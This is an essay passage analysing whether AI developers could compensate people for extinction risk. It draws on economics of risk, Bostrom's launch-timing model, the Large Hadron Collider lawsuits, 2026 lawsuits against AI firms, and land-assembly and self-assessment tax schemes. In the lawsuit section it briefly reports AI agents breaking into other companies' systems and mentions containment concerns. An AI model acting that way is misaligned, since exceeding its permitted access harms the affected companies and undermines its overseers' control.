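Uncertainty about the exact figure doesn't justify charging nothing, because even a badly wrong charge might be closer to the right amount than zero. Growiec and Prettner find that even if the risk is as low as AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates, which they represent as about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it.

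### Poor sellers and rich refusers

Poor people would accept the same risk for much less money. Suppose someone consumes $10,000 a year, a quarter of the American average, and has the same utility function as in the last example. To accept a 1% risk, she would need about $76 a year, or roughly $3,000 over 40 years. That is about 34 times less than the American's $103,000, although her consumption is only four times lower. For enough money, she would accept a risk of up to 57%. Jones makes the general point that people with little have more to gain from a gamble that could make them rich.

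She asks for less because a small sum does more for her and because her present life gives her less to lose. This doesn't mean her life matters less. Broome argues in *The value of life in the social cost of carbon* (2024) that anyone who adds up what people are willing to pay should first weight the amounts for differences in wealth. A developer negotiating individual prices would pay her $3,000 without any such weighting.

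The usual worry about dangerous industries is that a company will move the danger to places where people accept little money to bear it, as when a rich country ships its waste to a poor one. Extinction risk can't be moved this way because it falls on everyone, wherever the company builds its data centres. Cheap consent in poor countries would still help politically, since the developer could point to billions of people satisfied with their payment, but it would not make it easier to buy consent from the person who demands the most.

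That person may well be rich. In the same example, someone who consumes $4 million a year has a utility of 6.99, so the best life money could buy would improve hers by only 0.01. The highest risk of death she would accept for any payment is therefore 0.14%. If the risk is 1%, she is sincere when she says that no payment is enough. Sobel's Howard Hughes is in the same position, though he objects to a little smoke rather than a chance of death.

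If the scheme requires everyone's agreement, one person's refusal stops the project, even if everyone else has signed. Some people would also hold out strategically for a higher payment, as in Guidacres. If an authority sets the payment instead, nobody has a veto, but some people receive a sum that they sincerely regard as no compensation at all. A very high payment reduces their number, but not to zero if the actual risk is greater than some people would accept for any sum.

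### Paying with a share of the future

Since no company has $800 trillion, Soares would let developers pay part of the compensation with a share of the wealth their technology creates. This makes the scheme far more affordable, but it may also make it useless. Suppose a developer expects to own a tenth of an enormously rich future and promises to give up a tenth of its share. That promise could nominally be worth more than any cash payment. But the company spends nothing today, changes none of its plans, and owes nothing if the technology fails or kills everyone.

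Promising the public a fixed share of profits also does little to deter a company from dangerous projects. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a 50% chance of making nothing, for an expected profit of $50 billion. If it promises half to the public, it still expects $25 billion and goes ahead, however dangerous the project is. A cash charge that rises with the danger could stop the project.

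Soares doubts that a company can pay people with a future that doesn't belong to it. He also asks how much credit the company should get if a more careful competitor would have produced the same benefits a few years later. In that case, the careless developer has only brought the benefits forward by those years, and it should not use the rest of their value to pay what it owes. But a ban on such promises could block a project with a very small risk and an excellent chance of making everyone better off, just because the developer had no cash yet.

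Children can't make this sale themselves, so somebody would have to accept the money for the roughly two billion people under 15. A parent may agree to a risky operation because her child needs it, but few people think she may sell a chance of her child's death, even if all the money goes to the child. Parents also have more to lose themselves. Suppose the American in the example thinks extinction, which would also kill her family, is as much worse than her own death as her own death is worse than her present life. Extinction then has a utility of −6, and her limit falls from 14.3% to 7.7%.

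People who are not yet born are even harder to pay. They will never exist if the disaster happens, and they may have no grounds for complaint if it doesn't. *The Black Hole Case* tries to price their lives at $129,000 a year each, which makes $774 trillion for every year that six billion people would have gone on living. Multiplied by the years the Earth has left, the sum is too large to mean much as a debt. The case for preventing catastrophes doesn't need this sum either. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any special concern for the distant future, already justifies much more government spending on prevention. Compensating the people now alive would also take more money than any developer has.

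### Broome's objection, and what changes when everyone dies

In *Trying to Value a Life*, Broome (1978) calls the attempt to value lives in money "more or less doomed to failure". His argument applies to small risks as well as large ones.

Imagine that a new road will kill exactly one of 1,000 people, and nobody knows which. Each of them accepts $10,000 for a one in 1,000 chance of death. The government decides that the road is worth more than the total of $10 million, so it pays them and builds it. But suppose it could have learned who would die by waiting a day. That person would have refused any sum, so the cost of the road would have been infinite. Broome thinks that merely not knowing who will die can't turn an infinitely bad project into a good one.

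Economists can answer that governments have to act on what they know, and that each of the 1,000 people preferred the money to safety. A rule against every project that will foreseeably kill someone would also stop most road building. Still, the public seems to share some of Broome's intuition. In *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, Linnerooth (1982) observes that people appear to care more about saving a known person, such as a miner trapped underground, than about preventing future deaths of people nobody can name.

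Extinction changes the argument because we don't know whether anybody will die, whereas with the road we don't know who will. If we could learn the answer tomorrow, either all eight billion people would refuse at any price or nobody would need compensation. In neither case would one unlucky person die so that everyone else could have the benefit, as happens with the road. In that respect a gamble with everyone's life is fairer than the road, and Broome's case against it is weaker.

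In another respect, advance payment works less well for extinction risk than for the road, because extinction leaves no one to spend or inherit the money. When the road kills one person, the other 999 can still spend their money, and the victim's family inherits his. Estimates of the value of a statistical life come largely from the extra wages that people accept for dangerous jobs, and a worker who takes such a job knows that his family could live on the money if he died. Extinction would kill his family too, so the price of bearing that risk should be higher. Jones ends *The A.I. Dilemma* with a related warning. His models treat a 10% chance of extinction like an event that kills 10% of the population, since either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and if they are right, society should accept less risk than he calculates.

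Broome's example also suggests a reason not to buy consent too early. If a few years of safety research could show whether a system was dangerous, a developer that paid everyone before doing the research would be taking advantage of everyone's ignorance, including its own.

### The village that refused the money

Offering people money can also make them less willing to accept a risk, as it did in one well-known case. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, reports their 1993 survey of 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for a nuclear waste store. When interviewers asked residents whether they would accept the store, 51% said yes. When the interviewers asked again, adding that parliament had decided to pay every resident a yearly sum, support fell to 25%. The amounts they named ranged from about $2,200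 to $6,500.

Those who refused then received a higher offer, and only one changed their mind. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that many residents had been willing to accept the store out of a sense of public duty, and that the offer of money made acceptance a sale instead, on terms they disliked. They also considered whether a generous payment makes people suspect a greater danger, but few residents said they saw such a connection.

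The survey question was hypothetical, so nobody was actually turning down money. The waste also already existed and Switzerland had to put it somewhere, so a villager could reasonably feel that she should help. Few people feel a duty to let a company build a dangerous AI system, so there may be less goodwill for a payment to destroy. Even so, the survey counts against a scheme that depends on everyone's agreement, because a developer that raised its offer to win over the last refusers might create new ones. If an authority imposed the payment instead, it wouldn't need anybody's goodwill, but many people might feel insulted as well as endangered.

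### Are the benefits of AI a payment in kind?

A developer could say that it already intends to compensate people with cures for their diseases instead of cash. Cures have an important advantage over cash because extra consumption can't lift the American in the example above beyond a utility of 7, while a longer life gives her more years at that level. Jones finds that if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the highest acceptable risk in his model would rise from 7.1% to about 30% when γ is 2. Someone whom no amount of money could compensate might therefore accept the risk in exchange for a cure for ageing.

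The philosopher Nick Bostrom pushes this further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers AI far more capable than people and asks when the people now alive should want it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive will follow them unless something changes, so he compares humanity to a heart patient deciding on a dangerous operation. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left, and successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Launching it immediately at risk p increases life expectancy if

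(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends on the enormous gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's later models allow for people who value their first extra decades more than their last, and for the chance that waiting makes the launch safer. In these models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, often with a short pause once a system is ready, although it is much longer for some combinations of high risk and slow progress. Bostrom doesn't say that a 97% risk would be acceptable, and he warns that the analysis, which leaves out future generations, doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

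Timing aside, expected benefits are a strange kind of payment, because the developer doesn't owe them to anyone. If it cures ageing and sells the treatment only to the rich, a poor woman who bore the same risk has no claim to a share. Bostrom notes that the people who launch a successful system might gain disproportionately, but he leaves such questions aside. For the benefits to count as compensation, somebody would at least have to guarantee them to the people exposed to the risk.

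The 97% figure also depends on comparing launching now with never launching. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety research would halve it every year. By Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is about two and a half years from now, when the risk has fallen to 3.4%. A developer that launches today can't justify the whole 20% by pointing to the 1,400 years, because people could have had nearly all of that benefit at about a sixth of the risk. Launching today only gives them the benefit two and a half years sooner. Soares raised the same difficulty about the careful competitor.

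The benefits are also worth different amounts to different people. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, while the young and comfortable can wait longer. A dying man might gladly take a 20% risk for a cure, but his healthy granddaughter might refuse because she could expect the same cure later with much less danger. No launch date suits them both, and superintelligence can't be launched for one without the other.

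A surgeon needs a heart patient's permission to operate, even if he is certain, and right, that the operation is in her interest. Similarly, Bostrom's calculations could give a person good reasons to consent to superintelligence, but they are not a substitute for her consent.

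## Can one person's veto on an extinction risk be enforced?

A consent requirement protects people only if a court will stop a developer who ignores a refusal. Courts do this with injunctions, and a company that disobeys one can face heavy fines. With an extinction risk, the injunction has to come before the harm, so a judge must act on an event that may never happen.

### What a claimant must show

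In an American federal court, a claimant needs standing, the right to bring the case. She must have an actual or imminent injury, the defendant must be causing it, and a ruling in her favour must be likely to help.

Even a claimant who wins may not get an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a jury had found that eBay infringed a small company's patent, and an appeals court held that an injunction should normally follow. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and required the company to show that it had suffered an irreparable injury, that damages could not make up for it, that the balance of hardships favoured an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. A claimant may also ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops the activity before trial. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about navy sonar and whales, the Court held that a claimant seeking one must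 show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

English judges can also forbid a wrong that nobody has yet committed. In *Vastint Leeds v Persons Unknown* (2018), the High Court asked whether there was a strong probability that the defendant would infringe the claimant's rights, and whether the harm would be so grave and irreparable that a later remedy would be inadequate. An older decision, *Hooper v Rogers* (1974), sets no fixed level of probability. A judge applying it aims at justice between the parties, and so might forbid an act that is unlikely to cause harm if that harm would be exceptionally grave.

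Extinction is plainly irreparable, and damages would be useless, but the likelihood of extinction is harder to show. If a project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, a judge could hardly call the disaster likely, even though the expected toll is 80 million deaths.

The claimant might do better to rely on a risk entitlement, because the exposure is certain even if the disaster is not.

| | Right not to be killed | Right not to be exposed to a serious risk |
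|---|---|---|
| When does the injury happen? | Only if disaster strikes | When the developer takes the risk |
| How likely is it, if the risk is 1%? | 1% | Almost certain, if 1% counts as serious |
| Could money make up for it? | No | For some people, if they receive it in advance |
| What must the judge decide about the danger? | Whether disaster is likely | Whether the risk is large enough to violate the right |

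The judge still has to estimate the danger, because a tiny risk doesn't violate the right. But the claimant no longer has to prove that she will probably die.

### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

People have already asked courts to stop a project they feared could end the world, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The LHC is a machine under the French-Swiss border in which the European laboratory CERN smashes particles together. Before it started in September 2008, opponents sued in Hawaii and Switzerland, and others turned to German courts and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

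The Hawaii plaintiffs were Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, according to *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010). They alleged that the collisions might turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter, create a small black hole that swallowed it, or produce a magnetic particle that set off a runaway reaction. They named CERN as a defendant but relied on an American statute, the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before taking it.

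Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) for lack of jurisdiction. American agencies had paid $531 million of the Large Hadron Collider's $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council. Gillmor held that this was too little money and control to make the collider a major federal action under the National Environmental Policy Act. She made no finding on the danger. She wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but that the Act was not meant to let people conduct it in federal court.

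The collider had circulated its first beam 16 days earlier. Even a win might not have helped the plaintiffs much, because the statute would have required only an environmental study, after which the experiment could have gone ahead.

Wagner appealed and lost on a different ground. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that he lacked standing. It found that his fear was speculative and that he had not shown a "credible threat of harm". It also found that the American government's failure to write a study would not have caused the Earth's destruction. A ruling could not have helped him either, because CERN ran the collider and nobody had properly served it with the lawsuit. By then the collider had reached half its full energy.

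A group of physicists also argued, in a brief the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) filed for them, that Wagner had no injury particular to himself. That argument is worrying in a case about extinction, because a defendant could then escape a lawsuit by endangering everybody instead of one town. But the Supreme Court held in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that a concrete harm can support a lawsuit even if many people share it. The lack of a credible threat was the better reason to dismiss Wagner's case.

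A claimant named Schröter sued CERN in Zurich, but the court dismissed the case because a treaty gives CERN immunity. She also tried to make the German government use its CERN membership to prevent full-power operation. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in February 2010. It held that she had to show at least a conceivable way in which the experiments could cause the harm she feared, however large that harm, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough.

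In Strasbourg, opponents brought a case against Austria, another CERN member, and asked for an interim order to halt the collider. The court refused on 29 August 2008 in a short email that gave no reasons. None of these courts took evidence on whether the collider was safe.

### When the experts belong to the field on trial

The American law professor Eric Johnson wrote *The Black Hole Case* in 2009 to show how a court could have decided that question. His best precedent is a 1946 dispute in Kentucky. A coal company wanted to remove the pillars supporting its mine, and a railway feared that the mountainside would slide onto its track. Equal numbers of experts testified for each side. The trial judge refused an injunction because a slide would kill people only if it hit a passing train. The appeals court reversed his decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever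 odds".

Taken literally, that principle would have closed the railway too, since trains also kill people. A more plausible reading of the case is that judges will sometimes act on a low probability of death. But everyone understands how a landslide can hit a train, while hardly any judge could check a calculation about microscopic black holes.

Johnson explains that the usual ways of choosing between experts also fail here. American judges consider whether a scientific theory is testable and whether other specialists accept it. The only conclusive test of the black-hole theory is to run the experiment, which would destroy the Earth if the theory is correct. Acceptance among particle physicists is weaker evidence than usual because the complaint is that they have misjudged their own experiment.

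Weighing costs and benefits doesn't settle the matter either, because two small changes to what are little more than guesses can reverse the result. For an earlier American collider, Richard Posner estimated benefits of $2.1 billion, costs of $1.7 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $500 trillion, which gives a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raises the benefits to $3 billion, lowers the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and gets a net gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future lives, but including it would still leave a gain of about $950 million.

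Johnson therefore wants judges to examine how the scientists reached their conclusion. A judge would ask how settled the theory is, how likely the work is to contain mistakes, whether group pressure discouraged doubts, and whether the people assessing the danger had an interest in the answer.

He found several reasons for concern at CERN. Physicists said in 1999 that no foreseeable accelerator could make black holes. After theorists challenged that, the physicists said that any black holes would evaporate. When a leading theorist questioned evaporation, they turned to observations of eight white dwarf stars, and the observations of five of those stars came from a single paper. CERN staff wrote the safety report, which relied on a study by a CERN employee and a scientist about to take up a visiting post there.

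Johnson also borrows a formula from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Let *a* be the probability that a safety argument is sound, *r* the risk of disaster if it is sound, and *s* the risk if it is flawed. The total risk is

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*s*.

Suppose experts put the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' estimate.

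Nobody knows *s*. Johnson suggests that a judge might use the share of life-science papers that journals retract, about 6.3 in 100,000, as a minimum for the chance of a flaw. If *s* is one in 100, the expected toll among eight billion people is about 5,000. If *s* is one in a million, it is half a death. The formula gives a judge good reason to distrust the experts' figure, but the judge can't use it to calculate a replacement without knowing *s*.

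Some of his evidence of bias is also weaker than it looks. Four physicists who reviewed the earlier collider calculated, under pessimistic assumptions, an upper limit of one in 5,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth. He reports that they regarded a risk of that size as "comfortable", but the limit was not their estimate of the actual risk. "Comfortable" was still a very poor choice of word, and they later lowered the limit to one in 50,000 and stopped saying what risk was acceptable.

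Changing an argument in response to criticism can also be a sign of good science. Physics World explains that physicists first pointed out that cosmic rays have always struck the Earth without destroying it. Critics replied that black holes made by cosmic rays would fly through the planet, while those made by the collider might stay. The physicists answered that certain white dwarfs are dense enough to trap even the fast black holes, and these stars still exist. A judge who looked only at the physicists' motives might miss the strength of that answer.

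Johnson relies on a test that allows a preliminary injunction if the claimant raises "serious questions" and the hardships tip sharply in her favour. Some courts still accept serious questions about the legal merits, but under *Winter* the harm must be likely. Johnson thinks a black-hole disaster is plausible but very unlikely, so a judge who agreed with him would probably have to refuse the injunction.

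His argument that courts should hear such lawsuits is stronger than his method for deciding them. If courts always refuse to hear them, the scientists who want to run a dangerous experiment also make the final decision on whether it is safe enough for everyone else.

### Lawsuits to stop advanced AI

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits made a similar request about AI, asking the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they also want the court to bar AI systems from independently conducting or directing research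 into more capable ones.

California's attorney general made a narrower request four days later in his case over the Hugging Face attack. He wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the ones he considers unlawful, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Earlier attempts include a Hawaii resident's federal suit, which he describes in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, and a proposed class action from 2023, reported in Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*.

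| Who sued | What they asked the court to do | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous internet users, 2023 | Freeze OpenAI's development and commercial products until it adopted safeguards | No freeze followed |
| A Hawaii resident, 2025 | Keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until it demonstrated safety measures | No ban appears to have followed |
| Florida, June 2026, with a further request in September | Bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight | Request pending |
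| Eight states, October 2026 | Impose penalties and bar self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values | Recently filed |
| Four non-profits, November 2026 | Bar five developers from building more capable systems | Newly filed |
| California, November 2026 | Change OpenAI's practices and take certain profits | Newly filed |

No court appears to have ordered a halt. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

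These claimants have better evidence of a credible threat than Wagner did. AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems, and the non-profits can quote the defendants. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the complaint cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of a disastrous outcome. The experts in the collider case had a reason to play down the danger, whereas an AI executive who admits to a serious risk is speaking against his company's interest, unless he hopes to impress investors with how powerful its product is.

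Some of the quotations are weaker evidence than others. The non-profits also rely on Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but the Hawaii plaintiff, who used it too, conceded that Altman was probably joking. Past break-ins are better evidence of future break-ins than of extinction, so a judge might reasonably order better containment without accepting that everyone is in danger.

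State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, but the non-profits also face California's own limits on who can sue. A private party must have lost money or property to sue under the state's unfair competition law, and must have suffered a special injury that the general public did not to sue over a public nuisance. The attorney general can sue without showing either kind of harm. California law therefore relies mainly on a public official to deal with a danger that everyone shares, and that official can sue or settle without asking each resident.

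### How far an order reaches

A court can command only those within its jurisdiction. An American judge could order OpenAI to stop its work abroad as well as at home, but could not stop a foreign developer with no American business. CERN's treaties protected it in both countries where the collider stands. Johnson argued that an Illinois court could have heard a case against CERN because a laboratory near Chicago helped process its data. Even so, the court would have had trouble enforcing an order against a machine in Europe.

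Suppose six developers each impose an independent 1% risk of extinction, for a combined risk of about 5.9%. An injunction against five of them would reduce it to 1%. That would be a large improvement, but a person who refused the risk would still face the remaining 1%. The improvement might be smaller if the sixth developer used the others' absence to move faster.

Someone in Kenya would find a veto even harder to enforce. A Kenyan judge might order a Californian company to stop, but American courts rarely enforce foreign injunctions. They often enforce foreign judgments for money, so it is easier to collect compensation across borders than to enforce a veto.

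### A veto that nobody can buy

In theory, a factory facing an injunction can pay its neighbour to have it lifted, as the cement company could have paid the landowners near Albany. Suppose one person wins an injunction against an AI developer, and the developer pays her to ask the court to withdraw it. Everyone else is still exposed to the risk, so another person can sue, and would know how much the first was paid.

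The developer would be safe from further lawsuits only if it reached an agreement with all eight billion people, which is practically impossible even if almost everyone is willing. Giving everyone a veto therefore works as a ban. It is still formally a property rule, because the project could go ahead if everybody agreed.

The AI claimants mostly avoid this result by asking for conditional orders. The Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* quotes one of the non-profits' leaders as wanting a freeze until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say" in its future. Florida wants outside oversight, and the eight states want assurance about the models' values. Under orders like these, a developer could resume by satisfying a court or an overseer, and no one who still refused could veto it.

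### Is a ban the right result?

A ban may be what people should want for a grave risk. Hansson worried that vetoes would produce a society of stalemates, but his examples were driving and burning coal. A veto limited to serious risks of extinction, such as a 1% chance of killing everybody, would stop very few projects, and ordinary life doesn't depend on them. A court can also lift an injunction if the danger turns out to be small, but nobody can undo an extinction that the injunction would have prevented.

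However, delaying AI may do more harm than delaying the collider would have. Johnson thought the balance of hardships in the collider case tipped far beyond "sharply" towards an injunction, because stopping the machine would mainly have postponed discoveries and left staff idle. An AI developer could argue that delay would lose lives, since about 62 million people die every year. If AI would immediately end all death, a one-year delay that removed a 1% risk of extinction would save 80 million lives on average and lose 62 million, but a two-year delay would lose more than it saved. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, which is still very optimistic, a delay of almost 13 years could be worthwhile. This favours a pause over a permanent ban, provided that the developer can use the time to make the system safer.

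The case for a ban also depends on the size of the risk, and doesn't require anyone to have refused. A 20% risk of extinction is a strong reason to ban a project even if most people would take the gamble. But one person's refusal is a poor reason to stop a project if the risk is one in a trillion. An individual veto matters most between these extremes, where reasonable people disagree about whether the benefits are worth the danger. In those cases, it lets the most cautious person decide for everyone. A legislature that considered the risk too great could forbid the project without giving anyone that power.

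## What rules lie between an individual veto and forced compensation?

Some rules give people more control than a forced sale does, without letting any one person stop a project. For example, a group can vote to accept a risk for all its members, or the law can require consent only until a project meets a safety standard. Most of these rules come from disputes over land, companies and pollution, in which the losing side survives.

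### A vote that binds the minority

In 2008 the American law professors Michael Heller and Rick Hills proposed that neighbours whose land a developer wants should decide together whether to sell. They would form a land assembly district, which would negotiate a price for the whole site and put it to a vote. Everyone would have to sell if a majority agreed, but the town could not use eminent domain if the majority refused. An owner who disliked the terms could claim the ordinary eminent domain price instead of a share of the proceeds.

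In Guidacres, the 250 owners who ask for more than $16,000 each could no longer block the park, because the other 750 would outvote them. The district could also bargain for part of the $2 million surplus, which eminent domain leaves to the town. But the district and the town would then be the only seller and the only buyer, and they may still fail to agree on how to split the surplus.

A majority vote also doesn't measure how strongly people object. Suppose 600 owners value their parcels at $8,000 each and the other 400 value theirs at $20,000. If the town offers everyone $10,000, 60% accept and the sale goes through, even though the land is worth $12.8 million to its owners and the park is worth only $10 million.

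A higher threshold makes this mistake less likely. India's land acquisition act of 2013 lets the government take land for a private company only if at least 80% of the affected families agree beforehand, or 70% for a partnership between government and business (Gazette of India, *Land acquisition act*). The colonial law of 1894 had required no consent, according to PRS's *Explained changes that NDA wants to bring to land law*. Under the new act, owners also receive twice the market price of land in towns and two to four times the market price in rural areas. Even the lowest rate would give Taney $20,000 for a parcel with a market price of $10,000, well above the $12,000 he sincerely wanted.

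Either Indian threshold, 70% or 80%, would have stopped the sale that 60% of owners accepted. But the 80% rule would also let the 250 strategic holdouts in Guidacres stop the park, since only 75% of the owners would agree, while the 70% rule would not. No threshold can block bad sales and let every good one through, because the number of owners who consent doesn't measure how much owners would lose. Indian industry complained that the consent requirement stalled projects, and the government that took office in 2014 decided to amend the act.

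Under the act, only families whose land would be taken count towards the threshold. PRS notes that people who depend on the land for their living gained a right to resettlement but have no say in whether the project goes ahead. Deciding who should vote is easier when a danger threatens the whole world, because everyone is affected, although children and future generations still cannot vote.

A worldwide vote requiring 80% approval could authorize an AI project even if 1.6 billion people refused. Besides money, voters might demand protections against a survivable disaster, such as a compensation fund, insurance and the right to inspect the developer's laboratories. But no existing institution could hold such a vote or enforce the bargain. If the United States voted alone, about 4% of the world's people would be deciding for the rest.

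Compensation for a risk of extinction would have to be paid before the risk was taken, and a vote might approve a large risk. In the example based on Jones's utility function, someone who consumes $10,000 a year would accept up to a 57% chance of death for enough money, and most people in the world consume less than that. If a developer could somehow raise the money, a poor majority might vote to accept a 20% risk for everyone. A binding vote on land is tolerable because the dissenters are compensated, but here no sum would be enough for some of them.

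### Naming a price and paying tax on it

Another approach is to let each owner set the price of her land but tax her on that price. Anyone who offers that amount can then buy the land, and she can't refuse. Exaggerating the land's worth raises her tax, but if she understates it she may lose the land for less than it is worth to her.

The economists Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman worked out in 2008 how high the tax must be to make honesty the best policy. Let r be what the land is worth to the owner, x the price she declares, p(x) the chance that somebody buys at that price, and T(x) the tax. On average she ends up with

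r + p(x)(x − r) − T(x).

If she raises her price x by a dollar, she gains that dollar with probability p(x). A tax of p(x) on the extra dollar cancels this expected gain, leaving only the lower chance of a sale. That hurts her if x is above r, because she loses a profitable sale, and helps her if x is below r, because she avoids a sale at a loss. She therefore does best by declaring r.

In *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018) tested this tax and a simpler one on students. Each buyer faced four sellers, who each valued their parcel at $100,000 to $150,000 in the experiment's currency. The four parcels together were worth $300,000 to $1.25 million to the buyer. The 30 negotiations in each version used the same values, and a sale would have created value in 24 of them.

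In the basic version, the buyer made offers over up to five rounds, and each round of delay reduced his earnings. If he bought only some of the parcels, he had to resell them for $100,000 each. The only change under the simpler tax was that a seller who kept her land paid tax on the highest offer she had refused. In the self-assessment version, the sellers talked among themselves and each declared a price. A computer then bought all four parcels if the prices totaled less than the land was worth to it.

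| | Basic version | Tax on refused offers | Self-assessed prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who refused, or asked for more than, a price above their value | 48.3% | 51.7% | 94.2% |
| Average amount they held out for | $53,702 | $26,454 | $73,607 |
| Worthwhile sales completed | 50% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Share of the available surplus captured | 41.1% | 50.2% | 92.3% |

Self-assessment captured more than twice as much of the surplus as the basic version, even though almost nobody reported their value honestly. Excluding one group in which every seller asked for $1 million or more, the average exaggeration was about $42,000, which was rarely enough to prevent a worthwhile sale. The tax on refused offers also led to more sales, but mostly where there was little to gain, and its effect on the surplus was not statistically significant.

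The sellers had little reason to be honest. Under the formula, a seller who exaggerated by $42,000 while the others' prices stayed the same gave up about $930 on average, which was less than six US cents at the experiment's exchange rate. DeSantis and colleagues found from the chat logs that most groups tried to sell for more than their land was worth without scaring off the buyer.

It isn't clear that the tax caused the gain either. The self-assessment version used a computer as the buyer and lasted only one round, so no surplus was lost to delay. This accounted for almost half of the difference from the basic version. In *Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain*, DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2022) later compared self-assessment taxes with a control in which sellers also declared prices, but the prices did not affect their tax. Against that control, the advantage of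 the taxes was statistically insignificant or did not last. Much of the original gain therefore probably came from replacing several rounds of haggling with a single round of named prices.

That would still be useful for ordinary land. The obstacle may be political. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn concede in *Land Assembly with Taxes, Not Takings* (2018) that owners may dislike a law that forces them to sell, even at a price they chose.

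### Can people assess their own lives?

Calabresi and Melamed considered this kind of tax in a footnote and extended it from land to limbs. A person would declare what her leg was worth, pay tax on that amount and receive that amount if she lost the leg in an accident. They thought that if others could take the limb at will for the declared price, merely making people put a money value on their bodies would do enormous harm, some of which nobody could express in money.

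Suppose people instead declared how much they would want to bear a 1% risk of extinction, and a developer could go ahead by paying everyone's price. With eight billion sellers, the incentive to be honest almost disappears, because one person's price hardly changes the chance of a sale. If the developer's maximum payment is equally likely to fall anywhere in a $10 trillion range, a person who exaggerates by $1 million loses about five cents on average. If one person in 1,000 did this, the total would rise by $8 trillion.

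A flat tax would penalize exaggeration more heavily, but it would also penalize sincere refusal. Suppose the tax were 1% of the declared price each year. The average American in the earlier example wanted $103,000 for a 1% risk, so she would owe about $1,000 a year for declaring that price honestly. The person who consumes $4 million a year would not accept that risk for any sum, so any price she declared would be too low, and each increase would raise her tax bill. She could at least afford to declare a very high price for a while, unlike a poor mother who would never risk her children's lives for money.

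Landowners can accept such a tax as the cost of holding something others could use. It is harder to see why people should pay a tax to keep their own safety. The scheme has the same defects when the disaster is survivable, although more people could then sincerely name a price, because they or their families would probably live to spend the money.

### Consent until a system is shown to be safe

Under the rules discussed so far, an entitlement has the same protection throughout a project. In *Pliability Rules*, Bell and Parchomovsky (2002) describe rules under which the protection changes. For example, an entitlement may start under a property rule and move to a liability rule once a certain event occurs.

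Company takeovers work this way in many countries. A bidder needs each shareholder's agreement to buy her shares until it holds about nine-tenths of the company. It can then usually make the rest sell at a price that a court can review. Bell and Parchomovsky also include nuisance cases after *Boomer*, in which neighbours have an injunction until the polluter pays permanent damages.

For AI, the trigger could be a verified safety standard. A developer would need everyone's consent to build a dangerous system, which in practice means it could not build one. If an independent body found that the risk was below a certain level, the developer could go ahead without consent and pay for whatever risk remained. Airlines already operate under a similar rule. Jeb, the Amish farmer, never agreed to planes flying over his land. The law allows them to fly there anyway, but only if they are certified,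 and he can claim compensation if one injures him.

A strict standard would solve much of the problem with advance payment. Suppose the developer had to show that the chance of extinction was at most one in a million. At $10 million per life, it would then owe each person $10, or $80 billion in total. A group of large companies could raise that, but not the $800 trillion owed for a 1% risk. There would also be fewer people whom no sum could satisfy. The woman who consumes $4 million a year would now accept the risk for about $2,800 a year, though a payment of $10 would still be far too little for her.

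The rule would also give the developer a reason to work on safety, because it could launch the product only by passing the test. Damages would not give it that reason in the case of extinction, and neither would a permanent ban.

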